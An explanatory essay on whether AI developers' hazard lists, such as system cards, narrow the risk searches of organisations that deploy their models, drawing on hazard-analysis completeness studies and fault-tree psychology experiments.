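# Do developer-supplied hazard lists narrow what AI deployers look for?

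## What is a hazard list, and what would it mean for one to narrow a search?

A hazard list is a set of risks that one party gives another to use in a risk analysis. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, produce such lists in several forms. The best known is the system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers also issue risk reports, taxonomies of possible harms, and risk-assessment forms for customers to complete. Organisations that deploy the models often start their own risk analysis from this material, which saves them work and gives them knowledge that only the developer has. It may also narrow their search by fixing their attention on the listed risks, so that they miss others they would have noticed. No published experiment appears to have tested this on organisations deploying frontier models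 (the most capable ones), and most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

### Hazards, harms and who looks for them

Suppose a hospital puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions. A man writes that his chest has felt tight since the morning, and the chatbot suggests that he rest and book an appointment. The hazard is that the chatbot reassures people who have urgent symptoms. The harm is a heart attack that doctors treat hours too late. The risk is the combination of the probability and severity of that harm, following the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

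A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm in a given use of a system, so the same behavior can be a hazard in one use and not in another. For example, a chatbot that rounds numbers is harmless in a recipe app but dangerous when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby.

Hazard identification is the step of a risk analysis in which people work out what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), a national edition of an international standard on risk assessment techniques, puts the question of what can happen and why first in any assessment, followed by consequences and probabilities. If nobody at the hospital thinks of a hazard, nobody estimates its likelihood or builds a safeguard against it, and the finished analysis doesn't show that anything is missing.

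The developer is the organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others. The deployer uses the model in a particular product, service or workplace. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, further divides deployment into internal (a tool for the organisation's own staff) and external (a service for customers or the public). The hospital's chatbot is an external deployment. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer more broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model or system, which would make a hospital that rewrites its chatbot's instructions a developer too. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates the organisation that writes the list from the one that reads it. A software firm may well stand between them, selling a finished chatbot built on the developer's model and giving the hospital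 a second list.

No developer can be expected to write a complete hazard list for every deployer. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with a very large set of possible scenarios, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. For example, a developer may know from its tests how often the model invents a drug interaction, but it will not know that a hospital using the model closes its night-time nurse line at ten, or that two of the hospital's clinics have nearly the same name.

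### Four kinds of aid

People use the word "checklist" for aids that work quite differently. The European version of the current international standard, CENELEC's *Risk management* (2019), puts checklists, classifications and taxonomies under a single heading.

A closed list names specific hazards, and the analyst checks whether each one is present. The hospital's list might include "invents a drug interaction" and "reveals another patient's details". Standards Malaysia says that people without much expertise can use check-lists, and that they help ensure nobody forgets common problems. One drawback it lists is that they "tend to inhibit imagination in the identification of risks". It therefore recommends them mainly for checking that everything has been covered, after a team has used a more imaginative technique. This advice is based on a committee's consensus about good practice rather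 than on measurement.

A taxonomy supplies categories and leaves the analyst to think of the hazards inside them. For example, the workbook in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) guides assessors through aspects of an AI system such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (roughly, the actions open to it). It is hard to judge whether a taxonomy is complete, because a category can cover a hazard that the analyst doesn't think of. The category "privacy" in a sense includes the case of a teenager whose questions about contraception are still on the screen of the family's shared tablet when her father picks it up, but an analyst who reads the word "privacy" may not think of that case.

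In a prefilled template, the supplier has already answered the form's questions. One row might list inaccurate medical information as a hazard, rate its severity as "moderate", and record a disclaimer as the safeguard in place. The hospital only has to agree. Such a form passes on the supplier's judgements as well as the hazards, and the supplier may have chosen "moderate" with healthy adults in mind.

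Open prompts contain no hazards, so the analyst has to supply all the content. The usual example is the guide word, a short word such as "more", "less" or "reverse" that the analyst applies to each part of the system in turn. However, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that most supplemented their guide words with an in-house check-list of further prompts for each word. An analyst who nominally works from open prompts may therefore also have a list, and a finding about one kind of aid may not hold for another.

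### What counts as narrowing

Coverage is the share of a deployment's relevant hazards that the list includes. An unlisted hazard is a relevant hazard that the list omits. Recall is the share of relevant hazards that an analyst finds.

A hazard list narrows a search if an analyst who sees it finds fewer of the unlisted hazards than the same analyst would have found without it. Suppose all twelve entries in the hospital's finished risk register come from the developer's system card. This doesn't show that the card narrowed the search, because without it the same staff might have found only five of those twelve hazards and no others. One team can't do both searches afresh, because it would remember the first during the second. Experimenters therefore give the list to some groups and withhold it from others, then compare how many unlisted hazards each group finds.

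Four symbols make the comparison exact:

- *c* is the coverage of the list;
- *p* is the chance that the analyst finds a given hazard unaided;
- *pL* is the chance of finding a listed hazard after reading the list;
- *pU* is the chance of finding an unlisted hazard after reading the list.

Without the list, the analyst's expected recall is *p*. With it, expected recall is

*c* × *pL* + (1 − *c*) × *pU*.

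The list narrows the search if *pU* is lower than *p*, and widens it if *pU* is higher, as could happen when one entry reminds the reader of a related problem. Using a single *p* for all hazards is a simplification, because the hazards left off a list are probably harder to think of than the ones on it. The fair comparison is between *pU* and the unaided chance of finding those same unlisted hazards. If *pU* is compared with an average over all hazards instead, the list can seem to narrow the search when the unlisted hazards are just harder to find.

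A list can raise the deployer's total recall and still lower the number of hazards that developer and deployer find between them. In an invented example, 40 hazards are relevant to the hospital's chatbot, and the developer's list contains half of them (*c* = 0.5). Without the list, hospital staff find 40% of the listed hazards and 40% of the unlisted ones. After reading it, they find 90% of the listed hazards and 20% of the unlisted ones.

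| | Listed hazards found by the hospital (of 20) | Unlisted hazards found by the hospital (of 20) | Hospital's total | Hospital and developer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the list | 8 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Search with the list | 18 | 4 | 22 | 24 |

With the list, the hospital finds 22 hazards instead of 16. But the two organisations together find fewer hazards, because the developer already knew all 20 on the list and the hospital now adds only four new ones when it could have added eight.

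In general, the list raises the deployer's own recall whenever *c* × (*pL* − *p*) exceeds (1 − *c*) × (*p* − *pU*). With the chances in this example, the hospital's total would fall only if coverage were below about 29%. A study that counts only the total number of hazards found can therefore report a success even when the list has narrowed the search. The joint loss, as a share of all relevant hazards, is (1 − *c*) × (*p* − *pU*). This does not depend on *pL*, so improving the deployer's chance of finding listed hazards does not reduce the loss.

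This is why the second question matters more when the developer already knows the listed hazards. If the hospital works out for itself that chatbots invent drug interactions, it hasn't identified a new hazard. The hospital's distinctive contribution is finding hazards the developer missed.

The joint figure of 28 in the table applies only to a hospital that searches first, then reads the developer's list and combines the two sets of findings. A hospital that searches alone and never opens the list finds 16 hazards and misses 12 that the developer could have told it about. The count also treats every hazard as equal, but one entry that prevents a death may matter more than four trivial omissions.

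### Five methods of looking for hazards

Safety engineers have established methods for searching a system, and much of the evidence on completeness and on lists concerns people who use them.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team breaks the system into components or steps and states what each is for. It then asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what the effect would be and how anyone would notice. One step in the hospital's system might be a filter that passes urgent messages to a nurse, and one of its failure modes would be missing an urgent message written in slang. Some teams then rank the failures. Standards Malaysia describes a risk priority number, the product of scores (usually from 1 to 10) for consequence, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

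Guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first developed for chemical plants. A team from several disciplines divides the system into elements, agrees on the intention behind each, and applies the guide words in turn to find possible departures from that intention. It then looks for their causes and consequences. If the intention is that the chatbot passes urgent messages to a nurse at once, "no" suggests a message that never arrives and "other than" suggests one that goes to the billing office. Rushton and colleagues think a HAZOP could achieve a high level of completeness, but only if the leader and team are skilled at interpreting the words. The design under study also limits the search, so a team can examine the chatbot's medication advice in great detail without asking whether the hospital should offer that advice by chatbot at all.

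The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker and coarser alternative to HAZOP. The facilitator prepares a set of prompt words before the workshop, then asks the group "what if...?" or "could someone...?" questions and returns to the prompts when discussion slows. According to Standards Malaysia, the facilitator begins by asking participants which risks and incidents they already know of. A developer's list would naturally come up at that point, before the what-if questions have started.

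A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and traces back through all the ways it could happen, joining the causes with "and" and "or". The top event might be that a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) stays at home on the chatbot's advice. For that to happen, the model must misjudge the symptoms and the nurse must fail to review the conversation. Somebody has to name the top event before the work can start, so a fault tree helps more with analysing a known hazard than with finding new ones. CENELEC therefore lists it under consequences and likelihood, and lists FMEA, HAZOP and SWIFT under identifying risk. Wisakanto and colleagues add that fault trees are harder to apply to AI because engineers cannot easily break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system can produce new paths to failure that no one drew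 on the diagram.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the five. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) base it on the observation that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. In one of their examples, a car-hire firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

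An STPA has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Next they draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. They then identify which control actions could be unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios in which those actions would occur. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that the method can help to anticipate. At the hospital, a woman with kidney disease might ask the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen, without mentioning her kidneys because she assumes it can see her medical record. The chatbot then gives an answer that would be correct for most people but may be wrong for her, even though neither the model nor the website has malfunctioned.

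Leveson and Thomas also use the word "hazard" more strictly than most. They reserve it for a state of the whole system, advise analysts to name no more than about seven to ten, and treat "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" as causes rather than hazards. Most entries on the hospital's closed list would count as causes too. Analysts applying STPA and FMEA to the same chatbot could therefore count very different numbers of hazards even if they agreed on everything that might happen to a patient. A figure for recall or coverage means little without knowing what the analysts counted as a hazard.

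## How complete are expert hazard analyses?

A deployer's risk in relying on a hazard list depends first on how much the list leaves out. The longest record of such omissions comes from chemical plants, hospitals and defence projects, where trained teams have searched for hazards for decades and researchers have occasionally checked what they missed. None of this work concerns AI, but it shows what careful people overlook even when they can examine the system they are analysing, which a model developer writing for thousands of unknown deployments cannot do.

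### Why nobody can measure completeness directly

Nobody can say that an analysis found 80% of the hazards without knowing about the other 20%, and anyone who knew about those would add them to the analysis. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) ran into this problem in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, when they followed a new unit at the Danish chemical company Grindsted Products from design to start-up. They wrote that calculating completeness directly "to some extent begs the question".

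They also distinguished two meanings of completeness. It can be the share of potential risk sources that the analysts find, or the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. These shares can differ widely. Suppose a team lists nineteen ways for a hospital chatbot to garble a clinic's address but overlooks its tendency to reassure people with chest pain. The team has found 95% of the hazards, but those hazards account for hardly any of the expected loss.

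Researchers work around the problem in three ways. They can compare two analyses of the same system to see how far they agree, wait for accidents and check whether the analysts had predicted them, or use the overlap between two analyses to estimate how many hazards both missed. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a 1985 Finnish dissertation, Suokas calls agreement between independent analysts "reliability" and agreement with actual accidents "validity". Neither is the same as completeness. For example, two analysts can agree perfectly and still miss the same hazards.

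### Two workshops in one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two hazard workshops on the same day for an anticoagulation service in north London. Pharmacists in the service adjust patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. One group used SWIFT and the other used HFMEA, the version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Each group consisted of three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. Nobody was in both groups, and nobody had used such a method before. Both groups had the same two facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

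The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Two of the researchers, who had sat in on both workshops, compared the lists entry by entry. "Fail to identify need for physical examination" on one list clearly matched "Failure to consider physical examination" on the other. They called a match partial when the entries overlapped without being equivalent. For example, the SWIFT group named patients' transport needs, while the HFMEA group named special requirements in general.

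| | Risks on the SWIFT list | Risks on the HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

The two columns differ because one entry can match two on the other list. Agreement also varied considerably between tasks. For measuring how quickly a patient's blood clots, four of the five entries on each list had a full match, but for scheduling appointments, none did.

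Even with partial matches included, each group's list contained less than half of the risks the other group found (46% of the SWIFT group's and 42% of the HFMEA group's). If one group had been given the other's list to start from, that list would have lacked most of the risks the group found on its own.

Earlier safety work at the service had found problems that neither workshop dealt with. Root cause analyses, which investigate why a particular incident happened, had pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services. The governance board had spent much of its time on choosing and checking the blood-testing machines. Neither workshop group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood, or that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding as a general topic but "parked" it because it didn't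 fit the structure of the process, though one entry on the final list was about whether a patient had understood a new dose. Potts and colleagues described this comparison in prose and gave no counts.

The researchers attributed much of the gap to the task diagram, which covered only work under the service's direct control. The root cause analyses and interviews had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The researchers gave both groups the diagram, much as a developer supplies a hazard list, and both groups largely kept to the work it showed. But nobody held a workshop without the diagram, so we can't tell whether the groups would otherwise have looked further.

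The study was also small, with one group per method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of who took part. The SWIFT workshop lasted two hours and the HFMEA workshop six, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. Longer sessions might have made the lists more similar. Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seems less effective, partly because its participants said they had learned of no new hazards, but their table of answers shows all five SWIFT participants saying they had learned of new hazards.

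### Other paired analyses

Two teams can list largely different failures even when they use the same method. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two teams at separate hospitals in one English health trust. Each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Some of the difference may be because the hospitals had slightly different problems.

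Professional safety engineers with more time have agreed more closely. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Midway through the competition, excluding optional features that the ministry later dropped, one log had 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Each contractor had spent about 350 hours on early safety tasks, compared with the few hours available in the clinic.

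A different independent auditor made each comparison, which may explain some of this improvement. Caseley and colleagues also attribute part of the midpoint gap to differences between the two designs. Still, some of the hazards that only one contractor had listed were ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

Agreement also depends on how finely analysts divide the problem. According to Caseley and colleagues, independent analysts in one of Suokas's three HAZOP experiments agreed completely on the hazards. Agreement fell as low as 50% when he counted the events that could lead to an accident and the standing conditions that made one more likely. For example, two analysts might agree that methanol could catch fire but disagree about how it would escape from the tank.

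### Whether the mismatches matter

These counts don't necessarily mean that anyone missed a real danger. The teams may have worded the same problem differently or drawn the system's boundary in different places. One team may have written down trivial hazards that the other left out.

Differences in wording account for some of the mismatch. In *Four perspectives on safety analysis*, four Nordic companies analysed the same system and used different terms even for safety problems that they had all identified. One of the defence contractors wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. In the clinic study, the two researchers at first agreed only moderately about which entries matched (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches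 and settled their remaining differences by discussion, but 33 entries on one list and 42 on the other still had no counterpart, even a partial one. Wording could explain those entries only if the two researchers, who had watched both workshops, had missed dozens of matches.

Both clinic groups worked through the same diagram, so scope doesn't explain much of the difference between them, though it helps explain what both left out. It's debatable whether these omissions count as a failure of the method, but a patient whose doctor never hears about a changed dose is in the same danger whether the analysts overlooked the problem or ruled it out of scope.

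The unmatched entries in the clinic data also included risks that the HFMEA group considered serious. The group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it marked for further analysis. Of these, seven had no match on the SWIFT list, five had a partial match and none had a full match. The 58% without a match is the same proportion as for the HFMEA list as a whole. The seven included writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new one. The HFMEA group had listed two of the SWIFT group's three priorities but hadn't rated either as high risk.

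Severity ratings are unreliable, so the 12 may not be the risks that mattered most. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 failures from a facilitator's list. For half of the failures, at least one of the ten-point scores varied by more than five points. The defence contractors gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but for two hazards one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between their designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, could reasonably explain most of the disagreements.

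Shebl and colleagues also object to the risk priority number, because teams get it by multiplying three scores that rank failures but don't measure equal steps. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, as does one scored 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection. Adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A team can therefore identify a serious hazard and still rank it near the bottom.

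### What later accidents show

Some studies in process safety, the field concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, look back after an incident to see whether analysts had predicted the scenario. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) says that in such studies "figures of only half of the important scenarios identified are common". Its abstract doesn't name the studies.

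*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) assessed HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods using 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, 51 from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. Suokas and Pyy broke the incidents down into contributing factors and judged which factors the methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. They concluded that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, including 66% of those involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human actions, and 33% of those involving management and information.

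This supports the claim less strongly than it first appears to. No team carried out these analyses. The 55% comes from people who already knew what had gone wrong judging what the methods would have found, and hindsight may well have made the contributing factors look easier to foresee. The figure also refers to factors such as maintenance errors and misdiagnosed plant conditions, whereas Park and colleagues write about whole scenarios.

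Other results are higher. Caseley and colleagues report that in Suokas's experiments, HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. It also identified 89% of the hazards known from all the methods, counting only the types HAZOP is meant to find.

Taylor and colleagues estimated that their desk analyses of the distillation unit were about 90% complete. They had found around 200 significant hazard sources by combining several methods, and final checks and start-up revealed about twenty more that nobody could have seen on the drawings. Their calculation assumed that no hazards remained, and they made it immediately after start-up, when any remaining hazards had had little time to appear. One late discovery was that a single electronic fault could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noted this problem earlier, but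 an ambiguous entry on an action sheet had led to an incomplete repair.

Taylor and his colleagues studied similar plants for decades. In *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, Taylor (2016) reviews 92 quantitative risk analyses carried out over 36 years. The plants had 26 major accidents in that time. The analysts predicted roughly four in five of them, missing five according to one passage and six according to another. In *Unforeseen Accidents*, Taylor and Kozine (2015) report a similar figure for 132 plants, probably including many of the same ones. They found that 20% of the accidents came from scenarios that they call unpredictable.

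These analyses were more thorough than ordinary commercial work, and Taylor was judging his own group's record. His examples also show that "unpredictable" can mean unknown to the analysts. One accident was a hydrogen explosion in a diesel storage tank. The analysts had never heard of one, although a published account of an earlier case already existed.

There is less evidence from hospitals. Shebl and colleagues compared their two teams' FMEAs with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 39% to 77%. The other nine incidents were of only two types. Seven involved omitted doses, the most common type in the database, and two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection. One extra line about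 omitted doses would have raised the result from 59% to 91%.

Shebl and colleagues also sought feedback on the finished analysis from 56 staff who had been invited to the original meetings but hadn't taken part. Only three replied, all consultants, and one named omissions that included checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

Accident records are a biased sample of hazards. A hazard that analysts identify and engineers remove never causes an accident, so the record over-represents the hazards that analysts missed and makes their work look worse than it was. But the record also omits missed hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone, which makes the analyses look better, especially where the worst events are rare.

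Teams can also notice a hazard and still leave it out of their analysis. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, points out that teams sometimes discuss an accident and dismiss it as not credible, particularly if no member has experienced one like it. They also tend to record only the worst version of a scenario. For example, a team worried about the rupture of a ground-level pipe might recommend a barrier against vehicles, which would not prevent a smaller break caused by an object falling from a lift. Someone checking the record later has to decide whether the team predicted that smaller break.

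The figures run from 55% to about 90% and measure different things, so "half" is too precise. Deployers can learn more from the kinds of hazard the analyses missed. Suokas and Pyy got their lowest figure for management and information. Taylor traces one of his unpredicted accidents to a method that left out operator and maintenance error, and the clinic's most serious risks lay between organisations. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer's list will be weakest on the staff, procedures and handovers around the model, which the deployer knows best.

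### Whether STPA finds more

The studies above mostly tested methods that are at least fifty years old. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because computing, the role of people and the scale of production have changed so much. She proposes STPA instead. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, go further and say that only a system approach can provide completeness across plant, people and procedures. Baybutt disagrees, arguing that no method can identify every accident.

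Leveson's argument gives good reason to expect STPA to find kinds of hazard that FMEA tends to miss, but only a test can show how many of them a real team would find in a week of meetings. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2021) checked STPA and two other system-based methods for consistency and against an external standard. It did not include FMEA, so it can't show whether STPA or FMEA finds more hazards.

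It would be fairer to compare the two methods by giving both teams the same system and scoring them against a set of incidents that neither had seen. List length alone isn't a fair measure, because the methods count different things.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for hazards. Say the first team finds *n1* hazards out of an unknown total *N*, the second finds *n2*, and *m* are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the second team should find about the same fraction of the first team's hazards as of all hazards. So *m*/*n1* is about *n2*/*N*, which gives

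*N* ≈ *n1* × *n2* / *m*.

For the clinic, *n1* is 61 and *n2* is 72. The value of *m* depends on what counts as a match. The table below averages the slightly different counts from the two lists.

| Treatment of partial matches | Shared risks (*m*) | Estimated total | Different risks found by the two groups | Share of estimated total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a match | 16.5 | 266 | 117 | 44% |
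| Half a match | 22.75 | 193 | 110 | 57% |
| Full match | 29 | 151 | 104 | 69% |

Potts and colleagues count partial matches as half and use a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, which gives an estimated total of 190 risks. On that estimate, each workshop found between 30% and 40% of the risks, and the two together missed about 80. But the choice of matching rule alone changes the estimated total by more than 100. Loose matching raises *m*, which lowers the estimate and makes both groups look more thorough. This can tempt analysts to match loosely, especially if they want to finish the analysis.

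The formula assumes, unrealistically, that every hazard is equally easy to find and that finding a hazard in one search doesn't change its chance of being found in the other. Suppose there are 200 hazards, 100 obvious and 100 obscure, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team would find 70 hazards, and 37 would be on both lists, 36 of them obvious. The formula would then estimate a total of 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 hazards. Together the teams would have found 103, so they would conclude that they had found 78% of the hazards when they had found only 51.5%.

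This error always makes the estimate too low. If both teams have the same chance *p* of finding a particular hazard, and *p* varies from one hazard to another, the estimate tends towards (Σ*p*)² / Σ*p*², which is lower than the true total unless *p* is the same for every hazard. In the extreme case, hazards that neither team has any chance of finding add nothing to *n1*, *n2* or *m*, so the formula leaves them out. The estimate of 190 for the clinic therefore does not include needle injuries or any other risk that both groups could not have found because of the diagram or the participants' common background.

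Other departures from the assumptions make the estimate too high. One method may tend to find what the other misses. Some entries may also be false alarms, which are unlikely to appear on both lists and so usually add to *n1* or *n2* without adding to *m*. Since SWIFT and HFMEA direct attention differently, and some of the clinic's 133 entries may have been false alarms, 190 isn't a guaranteed minimum either.

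A high overlap can mean that both logs are nearly complete or that both contractors missed the same hazards. For the defence project, the final figures give an estimated total of 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47 hazards. The contractors had listed 46 between them, which suggests that almost nothing was left to find. However, both had worked to the same safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so both could easily have missed a hazard that none of those covered.

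The same thing can happen when a deployer starts from a developer's list. In the invented hospital example, 40 hazards were relevant and the developer had listed 20. Staff who searched without the list found 16 hazards, including eight of the developer's, so the estimated total is 20 × 16 / 8 = 40, which is correct. Staff who read the list first found 22, including 18 of the developer's, so the estimate is 20 × 22 / 18, or about 24. The hospital and the developer have together found 24 hazards in this second case, so the search would seem complete even though 16 hazards have not been found.

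## Do people notice what a list leaves out?

An incomplete hazard list would matter less if readers could tell roughly how much was missing, because they would know to keep looking. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can tell, mostly by removing large parts of a list and asking how much of the problem falls under "other". These experiments measure how likely people think the unnamed causes are, not whether people can find them.

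### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most had specific causes underneath, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh, catch-all branch was labelled "all other problems".

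In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the same researchers describe asking college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each branch caused. One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both short trees kept the catch-all, and the researchers warned every group in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

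Erasing part of the diagram doesn't change why cars fail, so the delays that belonged to the missing branches should all move to "all other problems". In an invented example for the hospital chatbot, staff divide 100 expected incidents among the categories on a form, first with five named categories and then with only three.

| Category | Full form | Short form, full transfer | Short form, missing categories ignored | Short form, partial transfer |
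|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical information | 20 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Missed urgent symptoms | 15 | 15 | 30 | 24 |
| Privacy breaches | 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Failed handovers to staff | 30 | (removed) | (removed) | (removed) |
| Misunderstood answers | 20 | (removed) | (removed) | (removed) |
| Other | 5 | 55 | 10 | 28 |

If staff fully account for the removed categories, they move those categories' 50 incidents into "other" and leave the remaining figures unchanged. If they forget the removed categories altogether, they divide all 100 incidents among the categories that are left, and every figure doubles, including "other". So a rise in "other" doesn't by itself mean that anyone has noticed a gap.

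The next table shows the percentage of starting failures that people attributed to the catch-all branch. The figures in the "ignored" column are the full-tree answers scaled up as in the hospital example, and the other figures come from Slovic and colleagues.

| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Short tree, if ignored | Short tree, actual answer | Short tree, full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
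| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if the missing branches had never existed. When the full-tree group's answers for the remaining branches are scaled up to total 100%, the battery accounts for 43.2% of failures, and the first group also put it at 43.2%. The researchers wrote that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind." The second group did a little better, although its tree lacked the battery, which students with the full tree had considered the most common cause.

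The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics' catch-all figure was more than twice what it would have been if they had ignored the missing branches, though still less than half of what it should have been. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so their advantage over the students is uncertain.

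A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a short tree judged a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. This finding may matter more to deployers, because a hospital that reads a short hazard list might similarly judge the whole chatbot safer than it would after reading a long one.

These results don't measure how often cars fail because of their ignition. The "full transfer" figures come from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, and those people may have been wrong too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, so people who saw the full tree may have overestimated the importance of the branches it named. The two sets of answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

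### Why the catch-all stays small

One explanation is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring very little to mind. Another is ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a bad connection in the ignition wiring, and sees no ignition branch, may file it under "battery", which would keep the catch-all small even though the person had forgotten nothing. A third possibility is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have named the main causes, in which case they can reasonably infer that few problems fall outside it.

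What would help the hospital depends on which of these is correct. If staff have merely counted failed handovers as "missed urgent symptoms", they are still aware of the problem. If they trust the developer too much, it might help to tell them how the developer compiled the list. But if they haven't thought of handovers at all, a warning that the list is incomplete gives them nothing specific to consider.

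Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was. Separately, they observed people generating causes, which isolated availability, and sorting causes into categories, which revealed ambiguity. They concluded that availability broadly threatened estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity worsened the problem wherever a tree's designers couldn't eliminate it. They could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

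This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people were just being sensibly trusting. It's weaker evidence about trust in AI developers, who know far more about their models than an experimenter needs to know about cars to write a cover story. A hospital might therefore defer to a system card more than participants defer to a diagram in a psychology experiment.

Knowing the subject reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the first of four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still moved too little to the catch-all. This agrees with the figures for the mechanics.

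Ofir's second experiment varied how many reasons for failure people had to generate. Those who generated more gave a *smaller* share to "all other problems". They had found the task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. The last two experiments indicated that this happens mainly to people who know little about the domain, while more knowledgeable people rely on the evidence they recall. An inexperienced hospital team that struggles to think of a tenth unlisted hazard could therefore become more confident in the list, when the struggle may only mean that the team doesn't know much about chatbots.

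### Support theory

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a general account of such results, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event usually seems more probable when it is described in more detail. For example, people give a higher probability to dying of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to dying of "a natural cause". Tversky and Koehler call adding such detail unpacking.

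Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the mathematics. Each hypothesis *A* has a degree of support, *s*(*A*), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. If either *A* or *B* must be true, the judged probability of *A* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

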